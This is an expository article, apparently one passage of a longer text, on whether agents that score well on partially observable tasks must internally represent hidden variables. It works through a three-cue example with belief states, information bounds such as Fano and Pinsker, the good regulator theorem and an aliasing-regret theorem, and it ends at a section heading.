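# Whether learned agents must represent hidden task variables

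## Hidden variables, memory and belief

A hidden task variable is a feature of a task that affects which action is best but does not show in the current observation. Examples include the other players' cards in a card game, the wear inside a sealed machine, and which of two rule sets a game is using when the game gives no sign of it. In this literature, an agent is any system that receives observations, chooses actions and collects a score, and a learned agent is one whose behaviour came from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote. When a learned agent scores well on a task with a hidden variable, the score suggests, but does not prove, that the agent worked out the variable from earlier observations (latent-state inference) and stored the result internally. A necessity argument tries to prove that any agent with that score, however built, must carry certain information or structure.

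A small task illustrates the issue. At the start of each episode, a fair coin sets a hidden bit to left or right. The agent then sees three cues in sequence, each of which independently points to the true side with probability 0.8. When a blank screen follows, the agent must go left or right. It receives a reward of 1 if its choice matches the bit and 0 otherwise.

An agent that remembers none of the cues sees the same screen in every episode, so it is right half the time whatever it does. This score of 0.5 is the blind ceiling, the best score an agent can get when its action carries no information about the hidden variable beyond the current observation. An agent that remembers one cue and follows it scores 0.8. An agent that follows the majority of the three cues is right when all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), so it scores 0.896. Remembering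 only two cues gives no improvement over remembering one. Both cues are right with probability 0.64, and they disagree with probability 0.32, in which case the agent can only guess, so it scores 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.8.

A long-run score of 0.896 therefore rules out an agent that forgot the cues. It is much less obvious what else it rules out.

### States, histories and memories

The standard formal description of such tasks is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It comes from operations research, where *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* illustrates it with the upkeep of a machine whose internal state the controller cannot observe directly. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, connected that work to artificial intelligence. Their definition has six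 parts:

- a set of states and a set of actions;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a);
- a set of observations, and an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. In the cue task, the state consists of the hidden bit and the stage of the episode. T keeps the bit fixed and advances the stage, O produces the unreliable cues and then the blank screen, and R gives a reward for a match at the end.

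The history is everything the agent has observed and done in the episode. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action, and the most general kind takes the whole history as its input. Such policies are unwieldy because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Three two-valued cues make eight possible sequences, and thirty make more than a billion. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Fox, 2016) therefore splits the agent into two rules. An update rule turns the old memory and the new observation into a new memory, and a control policy picks the action from the memory. Agents without memory, which act on the current observation alone, can do arbitrarily worse than agents with one, but they sometimes do well. Fox cites programs that played Atari video games well from only the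 four most recent screen frames.

A necessity argument must define memory as weakly as possible, because anything built into the definition is assumed rather than proved. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) defines memory as M = f(h), a function of the history h, and the history affects the action through M. M can be the activity of a recurrent network, a running count, or a pointer into a table. The argument depends only on which histories f maps to different memory states and which it maps to the same one. Mapping two histories to the same state is called aliasing, and an agent that aliases two histories has to treat them alike from then on.

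### One belief, step by step

One function of the history has a special standing. The belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the history. An agent can compute it as it goes along, without storing the history, by Bayes' rule. If b is the old belief, a the last action and o the new observation, then the new belief in state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b).

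The sum applies the dynamics to the old belief, the factor O weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state, and the division makes the resulting probabilities add up to one.

In the cue task the bit never changes within an episode, so only the weighing changes the belief, not the sum. The agent starts at 0.5 for left. If the first cue points left, the weight for left is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the weight for right is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Dividing by their total gives 0.8 for left. A second left cue gives weights of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which brings the belief to 0.941, and a third brings it to 0.985. The arithmetic is easier in odds, because each left cue multiplies the odds on left by four and each right cue divides them by four. Three left cues give 64 to 1, or 0.985, while two left cues and one right cue, in any order, give 4 to 1, or 0.8. The blank screen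 is equally likely under either value of the bit, so it leaves the belief unchanged.

The eight cue sequences thus produce only four beliefs in left: 0.985, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.015. The three cues agree in 52 per cent of episodes and split in 48 per cent, so an agent that always picks the likelier side is right 0.52 × 0.985 + 0.48 × 0.8 = 0.896 of the time. This equals the majority score, because the majority side is the likelier one after every cue sequence, and no other use of the three cues can beat it.

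### Sufficient, but not required

The classical result about belief states is that an agent that keeps its belief loses nothing by discarding the rest of its history. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) traces this use of belief states to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965).

Once the agent has the correct belief, its past actions and observations give no further information about the current state. An action's expected reward is the average of its rewards across states, weighted by the belief. The probability of each next observation also depends on the history only through the belief, and the update rule then gives the next belief. The belief can therefore be used in the same way as the visible state in an ordinary decision problem. Kaelbling and colleagues call the resulting problem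 the "belief MDP", and an optimal policy for it is optimal for the original task. The belief is a sufficient statistic or, as *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) puts it, a lossless summary of the history.

The result depends on the goal being expected reward. *Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes as Fully Observable Multivariate Utility Optimization* (2018) attributes the result to the linearity of expectation and notes that an agent with a risk-sensitive goal may need more information. For example, a gambler who must finish the night with a certain sum has to know how much money they already have, even if nothing about the game is hidden.

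The theorem establishes that an optimal agent can base its actions on beliefs, but not that it must. Nayebi makes this point in objecting to the habit of citing the classical results as if they settled the matter, because they construct one good controller without establishing anything about the others.

An agent can perform optimally in the cue task without keeping the full belief. Suppose that, by the time the blank screen appears, it remembers only which side had the majority. It still scores 0.896, the best possible, although its memory doesn't distinguish a history that warrants 0.985 confidence from one that warrants 0.8. That distinction matters if the agent can instead decline to choose and receive a certain reward of 0.9. An agent with the full belief then chooses a side when the three cues agree and declines when they split, for an average of 0.52 × 0.985 + 0.48 × 0.9 = 0.944. The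 agent that remembers only the majority side is 0.896 sure in every episode, so it should always decline, and it gets 0.9. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) restates the classical theorem in a form that explains this difference: given a known model of the environment, an exact belief is enough to compute optimal values for any reward defined on the hidden state. Because the same belief is enough for every such reward, it can contain more information than any one task requires.

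Kaelbling and colleagues give a richer example. An agent stands before two doors, one with a tiger behind it. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, opening the other gives −100, and listening gives −1 and correctly indicates the tiger's side with probability 0.85. After either door opens, the tiger moves to a random side and the problem restarts. They solved the problem over beliefs in advance and then turned the solution into a small graph, in which each node names an action and each observation leads to the next node. The agent can follow this graph without computing any probabilities. It listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, and then opens the opposite door. If listening accuracy falls to 0.65, the required lead rises to five and the graph grows. Controllers of this kind are common. *Recursive Filtering and Stochastic Control under Finite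 Partition-Based Observations* (2026) describes them as replacing the full belief with a finite internal state that partly summarizes the history.

The tiger agent stores a running lead instead of a belief state. From an even start, each value of the lead corresponds to exactly one value of the belief, so the two draw the same distinctions among histories. Such a reversible change of format is a recoding. The majority memory in the cue task is not a recoding, because it discards a distinction that the belief keeps. "The agent does not need a belief state" can therefore mean either that the agent stores the belief in another format or that it keeps fewer distinctions than the belief does. A necessity argument that fails against one of these claims may still hold against the other.

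### What training supplies and what the episode supplies

To follow the majority of the cues, an agent has to count each cue in favour of the side it points to. In every episode, a cue is more likely to be right than wrong, and matching the bit earns a reward. Training can build these facts into the network's weights. The weights cannot store whether the bit is left or right this time, because that changes from one episode to the next. The agent has to get the bit from the current episode's history and remember it while the screen is blank.

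People often use the phrase "the agent has a model of its world" both for knowledge fixed by training and for what the agent infers during an episode, and some of the best-known theorems concern only the first. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume an environment whose state the agent sees in full and whose dynamics never change. From the agent's policy they recover a world model, meaning information sufficient to predict what the environment does after each action. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, study agents that are lookup tables from the visible state to an action. These agents have no memory, yet the table as a whole carries information about the environment for which it is optimal. Neither result, as it stands, shows that an agent infers anything during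 an episode.

Whether a piece of knowledge can be stored in the weights depends on the task distribution, not on the type of fact. Fox notes that one can always treat unknown dynamics as part of the hidden state. Suppose that in half of all episodes the cues are wrong four times out of five, instead of right four times out of five. Their reliability, which was a fixed fact, is now a second hidden task variable. An agent that cannot tell the two kinds of episode apart gains nothing from the cues, because they are right only half the time overall. If each episode opens with a few practice rounds that reveal the answer, the agent can work out which kind of episode it is in and use the cues accordingly.

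### Shortfall and information

Regret is the shortfall of an agent's score from a benchmark. On tasks with hidden variables, the benchmark can be either the best policy that is told the hidden variable, which scores 1 in the cue task, or the best policy given only the history, which scores 0.896. The majority agent has a regret of 0.104 against the first and zero against the second. The regret of 0.104 is due to noisy cues, so no improvement in memory or reasoning would remove it.

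The choice of benchmark matters because an agent can have zero regret against the history benchmark without inferring anything about the hidden variable. If the cues are pure noise, right half the time, an agent that ignores them scores 0.5, which is the best any agent could do from the history. An agent can achieve low regret against the informed benchmark only where the observations reveal the variable.

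Nayebi uses the history benchmark in a normalized form. The regret at each history is one minus the ratio of the agent's chance of success to the best available chance. An agent that follows only the last cue goes wrong when that cue is the odd one out, which happens in 16 per cent of episodes. In those episodes its chance of success is 0.2 when 0.8 was available, so its normalized regret is 0.75. The average over all episodes is 0.12. Richens and colleagues also measure failure relative to an optimal agent, but their agents see the whole state of a fixed environment, so the two benchmarks coincide.

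Two further quantities describe what a memory holds. One is the mutual information between the hidden variable and the memory, which is the average amount by which learning the memory state reduces uncertainty about the variable. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Before any cue, the uncertainty about left or right is one bit. After a single cue, the probabilities are 80% and 20%, so the uncertainty falls to −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits, and one cue therefore carries 0.278 bits. The same calculation gives the following figures for other memories.

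| What the memory holds at the blank screen | Best score | Information about the hidden variable (bits) | Regret, told the variable | Regret, given the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.396 |
| One cue | 0.8 | 0.278 | 0.2 | 0.096 |
| Two cues | 0.8 | 0.461 | 0.2 | 0.096 |
| The majority side | 0.896 | 0.518 | 0.104 | 0 |
| All three cues, or the full belief | 0.896 | 0.594 | 0.104 | 0 |

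Storing more information in memory does not always raise an agent's score, so from the score we can at best infer the minimum information its memory holds.

Total variation distance measures how different two probability distributions are by the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A single cue points left with probability 0.8 when the hidden bit is left and 0.2 when it is right, so the distance is 0.6. The distance is 0.792 for the three cues together, and the same for the majority side alone. With a fair hidden bit and a two-way choice, the best possible score is one half plus half the distance, which gives 0.8 for one cue and 0.896 for either the three cues or their majority side. Total variation therefore rises and falls with the best possible score here, while mutual information can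 rise when that score does not.

### The question

Nayebi argues that an agent's task and score can reveal something about its memory, even if we assume nothing about the memory's format. If the agent has low regret, its memory must distinguish any histories that call for opposite and confident bets. Richens and colleagues argue that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, which an outsider can extract from its policy. Harwood and colleagues argue that optimal performance determines how much information about the environment a policy carries, but not what form an internal model takes. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent in constant contact with its surroundings can act intelligently without learning explicit representations of them.

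## How much information a given score requires

The four positions disagree about what a successful agent has to contain, but all are compatible with the weaker claim that if an agent scores above the blind ceiling, its actions depend statistically on the hidden variable. When the current observation is the same whatever the variable's value, the actions can depend on the variable only through the agent's internal state. The score sets a minimum on how strong this dependence must be.

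### The blind ceiling

Suppose an agent's action is independent of the hidden variable, given the current observation. The agent may still randomize, but its distribution over actions is the same whatever the variable's value. Its expected score at each observation is therefore a weighted average of the expected scores of fixed actions, so it cannot exceed that of the best fixed action for that observation.

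In the cue task, always going left and always going right each score 0.5. If the coin landed left 70 per cent of the time, always going left would score 0.7. With a 90 per cent coin, it would score 0.9, so a score of 0.896 would not show that the agent had used the cue.

The trained agent's score should be compared with that of the best blind agent, which may differ from the trained agent with its memory wiped. In the 70 per cent task, a wiped agent might always go right and score 0.3, which would make its memory look more valuable than it is. *Thermodynamics of Learning* (Sudo, 2026) avoids this by defining a memory's value as the gap between the best result with access to it and the best result of an agent optimized without access to it. The paper's theorems concern small constructed devices, with value measured in physical work. In one family of these devices, the memory's correlation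 with the world grows without limit while its value does not rise.

### Three bounds on one score

The hidden bit affects the cues, the cues affect the memory, and the memory affects the action. Each step can lose information about the bit but cannot add any, a result called the data processing inequality. The memory must therefore contain at least as much information about the bit as the action does. This lets us use observable actions to derive a lower bound on the information in the memory, even if we know nothing about the memory's format.

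Fano's inequality gives a bound in bits. Once we know which way the agent went, knowing whether it was right would tell us the hidden bit. For an agent that is right 89.6 per cent of the time, the remaining uncertainty about the hidden bit is therefore at most −0.896 log₂ 0.896 − 0.104 log₂ 0.104 = 0.482 bits. The uncertainty was one bit at the start, so the action, and hence the memory, carries at least 1 − 0.482 = 0.518 bits of information about the hidden bit. The majority side carries exactly this much, so the bound can't be improved.

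Chen, Guntuboyina and Zhang (2014), in *On Bayes risk lower bounds*, give the textbook form of the bound for N equally likely possibilities, in which the information in bits must be at least the score times log₂ N, minus one. This form rounds the uncertainty about being right up to a full bit, which makes it useless for a single hidden bit, where a score of 0.896 gives a negative bound (0.896 − 1). For a thousand equally likely rule sets, the same score requires at least 7.9 bits. Chen and colleagues also prove that the formula holds for any prior probabilities and any win-or-lose reward if the blind ceiling replaces 1/N. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) extends the result to any loss between 0 and 1.

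Let p be the probability that the agent goes left when the bit is left, and q the probability that it goes left when the bit is right. Its score is the average of p and 1 − q, which equals ½ + ½(p − q), so a score of 0.896 makes p − q equal to 0.792. Because the probability of going left differs by 0.792 between left and right episodes, the total variation distance between their distributions of memory states must be at least 0.792.

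The Pinsker bound compares the real set-up with one in which the coin is tossed again after the agent chooses, and the choice is scored against the new toss. The memory has no information about the new toss, so the agent wins at most half the time. Mutual information measures the difference between the two set-ups as the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, this quantity in nats is at least twice the square of the total variation distance between the set-ups. A win has probability 0.896 in the real set-up and at most 0.5 in the re-tossed one, so the distance is at least 0.396 and the information is at least 2 × 0.396² = 0.314 nats, or 0.452 bits (1 nat is 1.443 bits).

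| Score in the cue task | Fano (bits) | Total variation distance | Pinsker (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.007 | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| 0.7 | 0.119 | 0.4 | 0.115 |
| 0.8 | 0.278 | 0.6 | 0.260 |
| 0.896 | 0.518 | 0.792 | 0.452 |
| 1 (if the cues were perfect) | 1 | 1 | 0.721 |

Memories that carry the same number of bits can have different total variation distances, which are not measured in bits. Suppose a different set of cues left an agent certain of the bit in 51.8 per cent of episodes and ignorant of it in the rest. Its memory would carry 0.518 bits, as the majority side does, but the total variation distance would be only 0.518 and the score 0.518 + 0.482/2 = 0.759.

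Fano's and Pinsker's bounds are both in bits, but Pinsker's is weaker. It replaces Fano's curve with a parabola that is close to the curve near the blind ceiling and falls below it at higher scores. Pinsker's bound needs only the gain over the blind ceiling, so it applies to any number of options, any prior and any reward between 0 and 1. Because the bound depends on the square of the gain, small gains require little information. For example, if the blind ceiling is 0.5, an agent that scores 0.55 needs to carry less than a hundredth of a bit.

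### The minimum for every score

Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression, covers all such cases. Its central quantity is the least mutual information between a source and its compressed version that keeps the average error within a stated limit. Replacing error with reward gives a curve showing the minimum information required for each score. For the fair bit, this curve coincides with Fano's bound. For the 70 per cent coin, a score of 0.896 requires 0.400 bits, while Pinsker's inequality gives a lower bound of only 0.111 bits. The curve's slope is the additional information required per unit increase in score. It is zero at the blind ceiling of the fair-coin task, and at a score of 0.896, an increase of 0.01 requires about 0.03 more bits.

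In *Information and fitness*, Taylor, Tishby and Bialek (2007) derived a curve of this kind for bacteria. A cell's growth depends on outside conditions, such as the sugar supply, and on its internal state, such as how much of an enzyme it makes. Mean growth is linear in the probabilities with which the cell responds to each condition, and mutual information is convex in them, so every level of mean growth has a way of responding that uses the least information.

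Taylor and colleagues used a published estimate of how *E. coli* grows on lactose to compute the minimum information a cell needs for each growth advantage. The largest possible mean advantage was 1.6 per cent. A cell could get about 1 per cent with almost no information about the sugar level, so that figure corresponds to a blind ceiling. Much of the rest took less than one bit, but the last 0.1 per cent took well over one. Near the maximum, halving the remaining shortfall takes another half a bit for each gene the cell has to control. Taylor and colleagues estimate that real gene regulation can transmit less than three bits and usually less than two, so the minimum needed could be close to the most a cell can transmit.

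*Statistical mechanics for metabolic networks during steady-state growth* (2017) reports that a model of *E. coli* metabolism needs at least about 40 bits of information to reach 80 per cent of its maximal growth rate. *Asymptotic Cellular Growth Rate as the Effective Information Utilization Rate* (2013) subtracts the information a cell fails to use from the information it senses, and only the remainder contributes to growth.

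Taylor and colleagues extend their argument to animals. They argue that an animal that earns a given reward across varied conditions must have neural representations that carry a minimum number of bits about those conditions. What they derive is a statistical dependence between an internal state and the world, which is weaker than "representation" suggests. This dependence is on present conditions, whereas the information Harwood and colleagues find in an optimal policy is about an environment's dynamics.

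### Control without reward

A similar, older result does not use a reward function. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd measure control by how much a controller reduces a system's entropy, which is the uncertainty about its final state. A controller that observes the system can reduce this entropy by at most the largest reduction a blind controller can achieve, plus the mutual information between the controller and the system's initial state.

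A simple example is a system in state 0 or 1, which the controller can either leave alone or flip. Flipping it without knowing the state never makes the outcome more predictable, but a controller that knows the state can always bring it to 0.

The same rule applies to the cue task. Suppose the agent could flip the hidden bit, and did so whenever the majority of the cues pointed right. The bit would end up on the left with probability 0.896, so its entropy would fall from 1 bit to 0.482. This reduction of 0.518 bits equals the information that the majority side carries about the hidden bit. If the agent could instead reset the bit to left, whatever its value, it would need no cues. Touchette and Lloyd make the same point about dissipative actions, which force several starting states into one.

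In a chaotic system, small differences in position grow by an average factor of 2^λ per step, so the controller must gather at least λ bits per step indefinitely just to stop the uncertainty from growing.

Reducing entropy is only part of most goals, and Touchette and Lloyd describe it as a prerequisite for control. Harwood and colleagues add that the theorem covers a single time step. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to general convex cost functions.

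### Paying for memory at every step

The bounds so far apply to the moment of choice, but an agent also has to remember the information it needs from earlier steps. Fox and Tishby (2012), in *Bounded Planning in Passive POMDPs*, study this problem for tasks in which actions affect the cost but not the state of the world, as in the cue task. They set separate limits on how much information can pass from one memory state to the next and from the senses into memory. Keeping the exact belief may take more information than these limits allow, so the problem is to find the memory that minimizes cost within them.

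Fox and Tishby give an algorithm that always finds the best solution for the last step alone. The problem over the whole sequence has many local optima, because remembering something now is less useful if a later step discards it. Fox describes the same problem with attention, where an agent cannot use information it does not attend to and has no reason to attend to information it does not use. An optimizer can therefore settle on a poor memory scheme that no small change improves.

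In the cue task, the agent needs the most memory after the second cue, when following the majority requires it to distinguish three situations: two lefts, two rights and a split. By the blank screen it needs only two memory states, one for each side. An agent limited to two states throughout cannot reach 0.896. Its best strategy is to remember whether the first two cues both pointed left, go left if they did, and otherwise follow the third cue, which scores 0.848.

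### When a score is evidence

A score supports a conclusion about memory only under certain conditions.

- The hidden variable must change which action is best. If going left paid 1 in every episode, a perfect score would require no information about the bit.
- The current observation must not reveal the variable. If a fourth cue, also right with probability 0.8, replaced the blank screen, the blind ceiling would rise to 0.8. A score of 0.896 would then require only 0.240 bits from memory beyond what the screen shows. An agent can also escape the ceiling by leaving information in its surroundings and reading it back, for instance by standing on the side the cues favoured.
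- Evidence must arrive before the choice. Without cues, nobody can beat 0.5 in the long run, so an agent that does has found a leak in the task. A long-run score above 0.896 with the cues present would also point to a leak.
- The score must exceed the blind ceiling by more than sampling error. Over 100 episodes, a blind agent's score has a standard error of 0.05, and the best of a hundred blind agents will typically score around 0.62.

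Sampling error also weakens the bounds. If an agent averages 0.896 over 1,000 episodes, the 95 per cent interval for its true score extends down to about 0.877. At that score, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.46 bits instead of 0.518.

### Information is not memory size

Storing the majority side takes two memory states, or one full bit, but carries only 0.518 bits about the hidden variable. The 0.518 bits is therefore not the amount of memory the agent needs. The difference is small here but very large in other cases.

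Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, warn against this reading for agents that predict a sequence. A memory that retains everything in the past that bears on the future can need to be larger than the mutual information between past and future. Citing earlier work, they report that the gap is exponential in some cases.

They cite *The Communication Complexity of Correlation*, by Harsha, Jain and colleagues. Alice and Bob represent the past and the future, and a message from Alice represents the memory. Someone picks a position between 1 and n and a bit value, both at random. Alice's string and Bob's are then random strings of n bits, except that both have the chosen value at the chosen position. Alice sees only her own string and must send a message that lets Bob generate his with the right probabilities. She can send a random position and her bit at that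 position, which takes 21 bits when n is a million. Harsha and colleagues prove that the message must grow in proportion to log n, whatever method she uses. Yet the mutual information between the strings shrinks towards zero as n grows, because two strings guaranteed to agree at only one unknown position are almost unrelated.

Harsha and colleagues state the result as follows: the message length has no upper bound that is linear in the mutual information. They also show that the two nearly match if Alice and Bob share a long list of random strings in advance, since Alice can then send the index of a suitable string. Sharan and colleagues regard such a shared list as irrelevant to sequential prediction.

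The example requires Bob's string to have exactly the right distribution, which is much more than a good score usually requires. Sharan and colleagues prove that good average prediction can take very little memory. If I is the mutual information between past and future, a predictor that sees only the last I/ε observations has an average error of at most ε relative to the best predictor that sees the whole past. For a sequence that endlessly repeats a fixed string of n binary digits, a window of roughly log n digits is enough. They see this partly as a weakness of average error, because a predictor can score well while missing the few steps that depend on the distant past. The cue task avoids this weakness by rewarding only the choice after the blank screen.

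Mutual information is thus a lower bound on memory size, and sometimes a very low one. It also does not show how the agent chooses. Agents that count the cues, apply Bayes' rule, or look up the sequence in a table of eight entries can all score 0.896 and satisfy every bound above. Even an exact count of the bits would not show which histories a memory distinguishes. An agent that remembers only the first cue and one that remembers only the third each carry 0.278 bits and score 0.8, but they choose opposite directions after the sequence left, left, right.

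## The case that good performance forces memory to separate hidden situations

Several theorems address which histories an agent's memory must distinguish. Most of them consider situations that look the same to the agent but require different actions, and conclude that a successful agent must be in a different internal state in each. These theorems descend from a 1970 result in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. People often cite that result for a stronger claim than its proof supports.

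### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that anything that controls a system well has to model it. A regulator is anything that acts on a system to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. They hoped the proof would give brain science a theoretical basis, because a brain regulates the conditions for its owner's survival.

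Conant and Ashby's set-up has three variables. S is the state of the system, which varies at random. R is the regulator's action, which may depend on S and may also be partly random. Together S and R determine the outcome Z. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z, making the outcome as predictable as possible.

Suppose that in some state s an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. Shifting a little probability, in that state only, towards the action whose outcome is more common overall would make the distribution over outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, which contradicts the assumption that the regulator was optimal. So all the actions an optimal regulator uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. The regulator can therefore drop all but one of them without loss, which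 makes its action a function of the system's state, R = h(S).

In the theorem, "model" means only that function. Conant and Ashby concede that an optimal regulator may randomize among interchangeable actions and so fail to be a model, but they dismiss such regulators as "unnecessarily complex". The word "every" in their title therefore applies only to the simplest optimal regulators. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues conclude in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025) that the theorem doesn't strictly establish what its title claims, even in its own terms.

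The theorem's definition of a model also admits constant functions. Suppose the regulator in the cue task has a button that resets the hidden bit to left. If it presses the button in every episode, the outcome has zero entropy and the regulator uses no randomness, so it is both optimal and simple. By the theorem's definition it is a model of the bit, although its action carries no information about the bit. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) makes the same objection, that it isn't sensible to call a regulator a model of the system if it does the same thing whatever state the system is in. Low entropy is also a weak standard of success, since a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit meets it.

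In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. More importantly here, he notes that in the proof the regulator sees S directly, which in the cue task would mean showing the agent the bit. The theorem as proved therefore has no bearing on whether an agent must work out something it cannot see.

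Some of these limits are easy to remove. The theorem can be extended to a regulator that sees only some evidence about S and maximizes expected reward instead of minimizing entropy. When two pieces of evidence support the same belief about S, they pose the same decision problem, so the simplest optimal regulator acts the same way on both, and its action is a function of the belief. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also removes the assumption that S and R together fix the outcome. But as Wentworth stresses, these versions show only that the regulator is equivalent to one that first computes the belief and then acts on it. A lookup table from evidence to action would meet this condition without computing a belief.

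Virgo and colleagues keep the slogan by redefining "model". They count an agent as a good regulator if there are starting conditions from which the agent and its environment stay within a set of acceptable states indefinitely. An outside observer can then always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about which environment states are possible, which sensory input updates consistently. The theorem needs almost no assumptions, but the beliefs depend on choices the observer makes, and they may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues use this possible triviality to explain how many simple robots and simulated creatures do their tasks with no apparent model. Because trivial models satisfy the theorem, it is little help in determining whether a particular agent tracks a particular hidden variable.

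The internal model principle in control engineering, published by Francis and Wonham in 1976, is a stricter relative of the good regulator theorem. It applies to linear controllers that must remove an error completely, even if the engineer's figures for the system are slightly wrong. Such a controller must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance. For example, a car's cruise control may have to hold an exact speed on a long hill whose slope it cannot measure. The throttle must stay open by the right amount even when the speed error is zero, so something other than the current error has to hold it there. An integrator can do this by adding up past errors until no error remains. The designer builds in its rule, which is to keep its value unless a new error arrives, and this rule copies the dynamics of a constant slope. The value itself is set during the drive and depends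 on the particular hill. The principle proves that an internal model is necessary, but only for exact regulation in a restricted class of systems. Virgo and colleagues note that attempts to extend the good regulator theorem often need strong assumptions of this kind.

### Evidence now, decision later

Wentworth's main repair puts a memory between the evidence and the decision. The regulator stores part of the information it receives and discards the rest. It then receives further information, which determines the decision problem it faces (Wentworth calls this a "game"), and must act using only the stored part and the new information.

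Suppose the memory is as small as it can be while still allowing optimal play in every game. If two pieces of evidence support the same belief about the hidden state, the best plan is the same for both, so the smallest memory does not separate them. Suppose also that for any two different beliefs, the best actions differ in at least one game. The memory must then separate any two pieces of evidence that support different beliefs, because that game may come up. So the memory, whatever its format, separates two pieces of evidence exactly when they support different beliefs.

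In the cue task, two games are enough to separate the agent's four possible beliefs. In the first, the agent chooses between left and right. In the second, it can instead take a certain reward of 0.9. The first game separates beliefs in left of 0.985 and 0.8 from beliefs of 0.2 and 0.015. The second separates 0.985 from 0.8 and 0.015 from 0.2, because the agent should take the certain reward only when its belief is 0.8 or 0.2. An agent that finds out only at the blank screen whether the certain reward is available must therefore keep all four beliefs distinct in memory.

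This result answers the objection about constant regulators, and the regulator no longer observes the hidden state. But it assumes exactly optimal play and the smallest possible memory, and trained networks rarely meet either condition. It doesn't apply to an agent that scores even one per cent below the optimum.

### Opposite bets from one memory state

Nayebi, in a paper for the 2026 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, drops both assumptions. The agent may make mistakes, randomize, and store any amount of extra information. The theorem limits only which hidden situations the agent can confuse while still performing well.

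The argument has the agent bet on the future. A test consists of a sequence of actions and an event that may occur while the agent carries them out. Before acting, the agent predicts whether the event will occur, and it wins if it is right. The agent knows which test it faces, and its prediction does not affect the environment. In the cue task, the choice between left and right is already a bet of this kind. Nayebi argues that adding such a bet to other tasks loses no generality, because any agent can commit to one of two plans before it acts.

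Take a single bet after a single history. Let the likelier outcome have probability ½ + m, where m is the margin, and let w be the probability that the agent bets on the less likely one. The best available chance of winning is ½ + m, and the agent's chance is ½ + m − 2mw. The agent's normalized regret is therefore

δ = w × 4m ÷ (1 + 2m).

The factor multiplying w increases with the margin. If the margin is at least γ, the regret is at least w × c(γ), where c(γ) = 4γ ÷ (1 + 2γ).

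Suppose two histories, h and h′, end with the same observation and lead to the same memory state. Suppose also that the event has a probability of at least ½ + γ after h and at most ½ − γ after h′, so the agent should bet on it after h and against it after h′. Because everything that could influence the bet is the same after both histories, the agent bets on the event with the same probability q. It errs with probability 1 − q after h and q after h′. These probabilities add up to one, so changing q can move errors from one history to the other but cannot reduce their sum. The agent's average regret over the pair is therefore at least c(γ)/2.

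To extend this to a whole evaluation, draw a pair of histories and a test at random. The aliased mass is the probability that the two histories share a memory state and that the test calls for opposite bets on them, each with a margin of at least γ. Every such draw contributes at least c(γ)/2 to the average regret, so

average regret ≥ aliased mass × c(γ) ÷ 2.

With a margin of 0.3, c is 1.2 ÷ 1.6 = 0.75. If the aliased mass is 0.2, the average regret is at least 0.2 × 0.75 ÷ 2 = 0.075. Conversely, an agent with a measured regret of 0.03 at that margin can have an aliased mass of at most 2 × 0.03 ÷ 0.75 = 0.08, regardless of its design.

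In the cue task, an agent that remembers only the last cue meets the bound exactly. It ends in the same memory state after left-left-right and right-right-right, although left is correct with probability 0.8 after the first sequence and 0.015 after the second. It goes right both times, so its normalized regret is 0.75 after the first sequence and zero after the second. The average is 0.375, which equals c(0.3)/2.

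For this agent, the result also depends heavily on which pairs the evaluator compares. If the evaluator had compared each sequence only with its mirror image, such as left-left-right with right-right-left, the last cues would always have differed, so the agent would have aliased none of the pairs. Applying the theorem would then not have exposed any problem with its memory.

The proof uses only the fact that equal inputs to the action rule produce equal actions. It does not refer to probabilities inside the agent, Bayes' rule or the layout of a network, which makes the result hard to dispute but also limits what it establishes. An agent that stores the three cues verbatim and counts them only when the screen goes blank satisfies the theorem, as does one that updates a belief after every cue. Low regret requires the agent to have the information that distinguishes the histories when it chooses,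 but does not determine when it draws the inference. Under extra assumptions, Nayebi also proves that two near-perfect agents whose memories contain no surplus distinctions must agree up to recoding.

### Which bets an evaluation must contain

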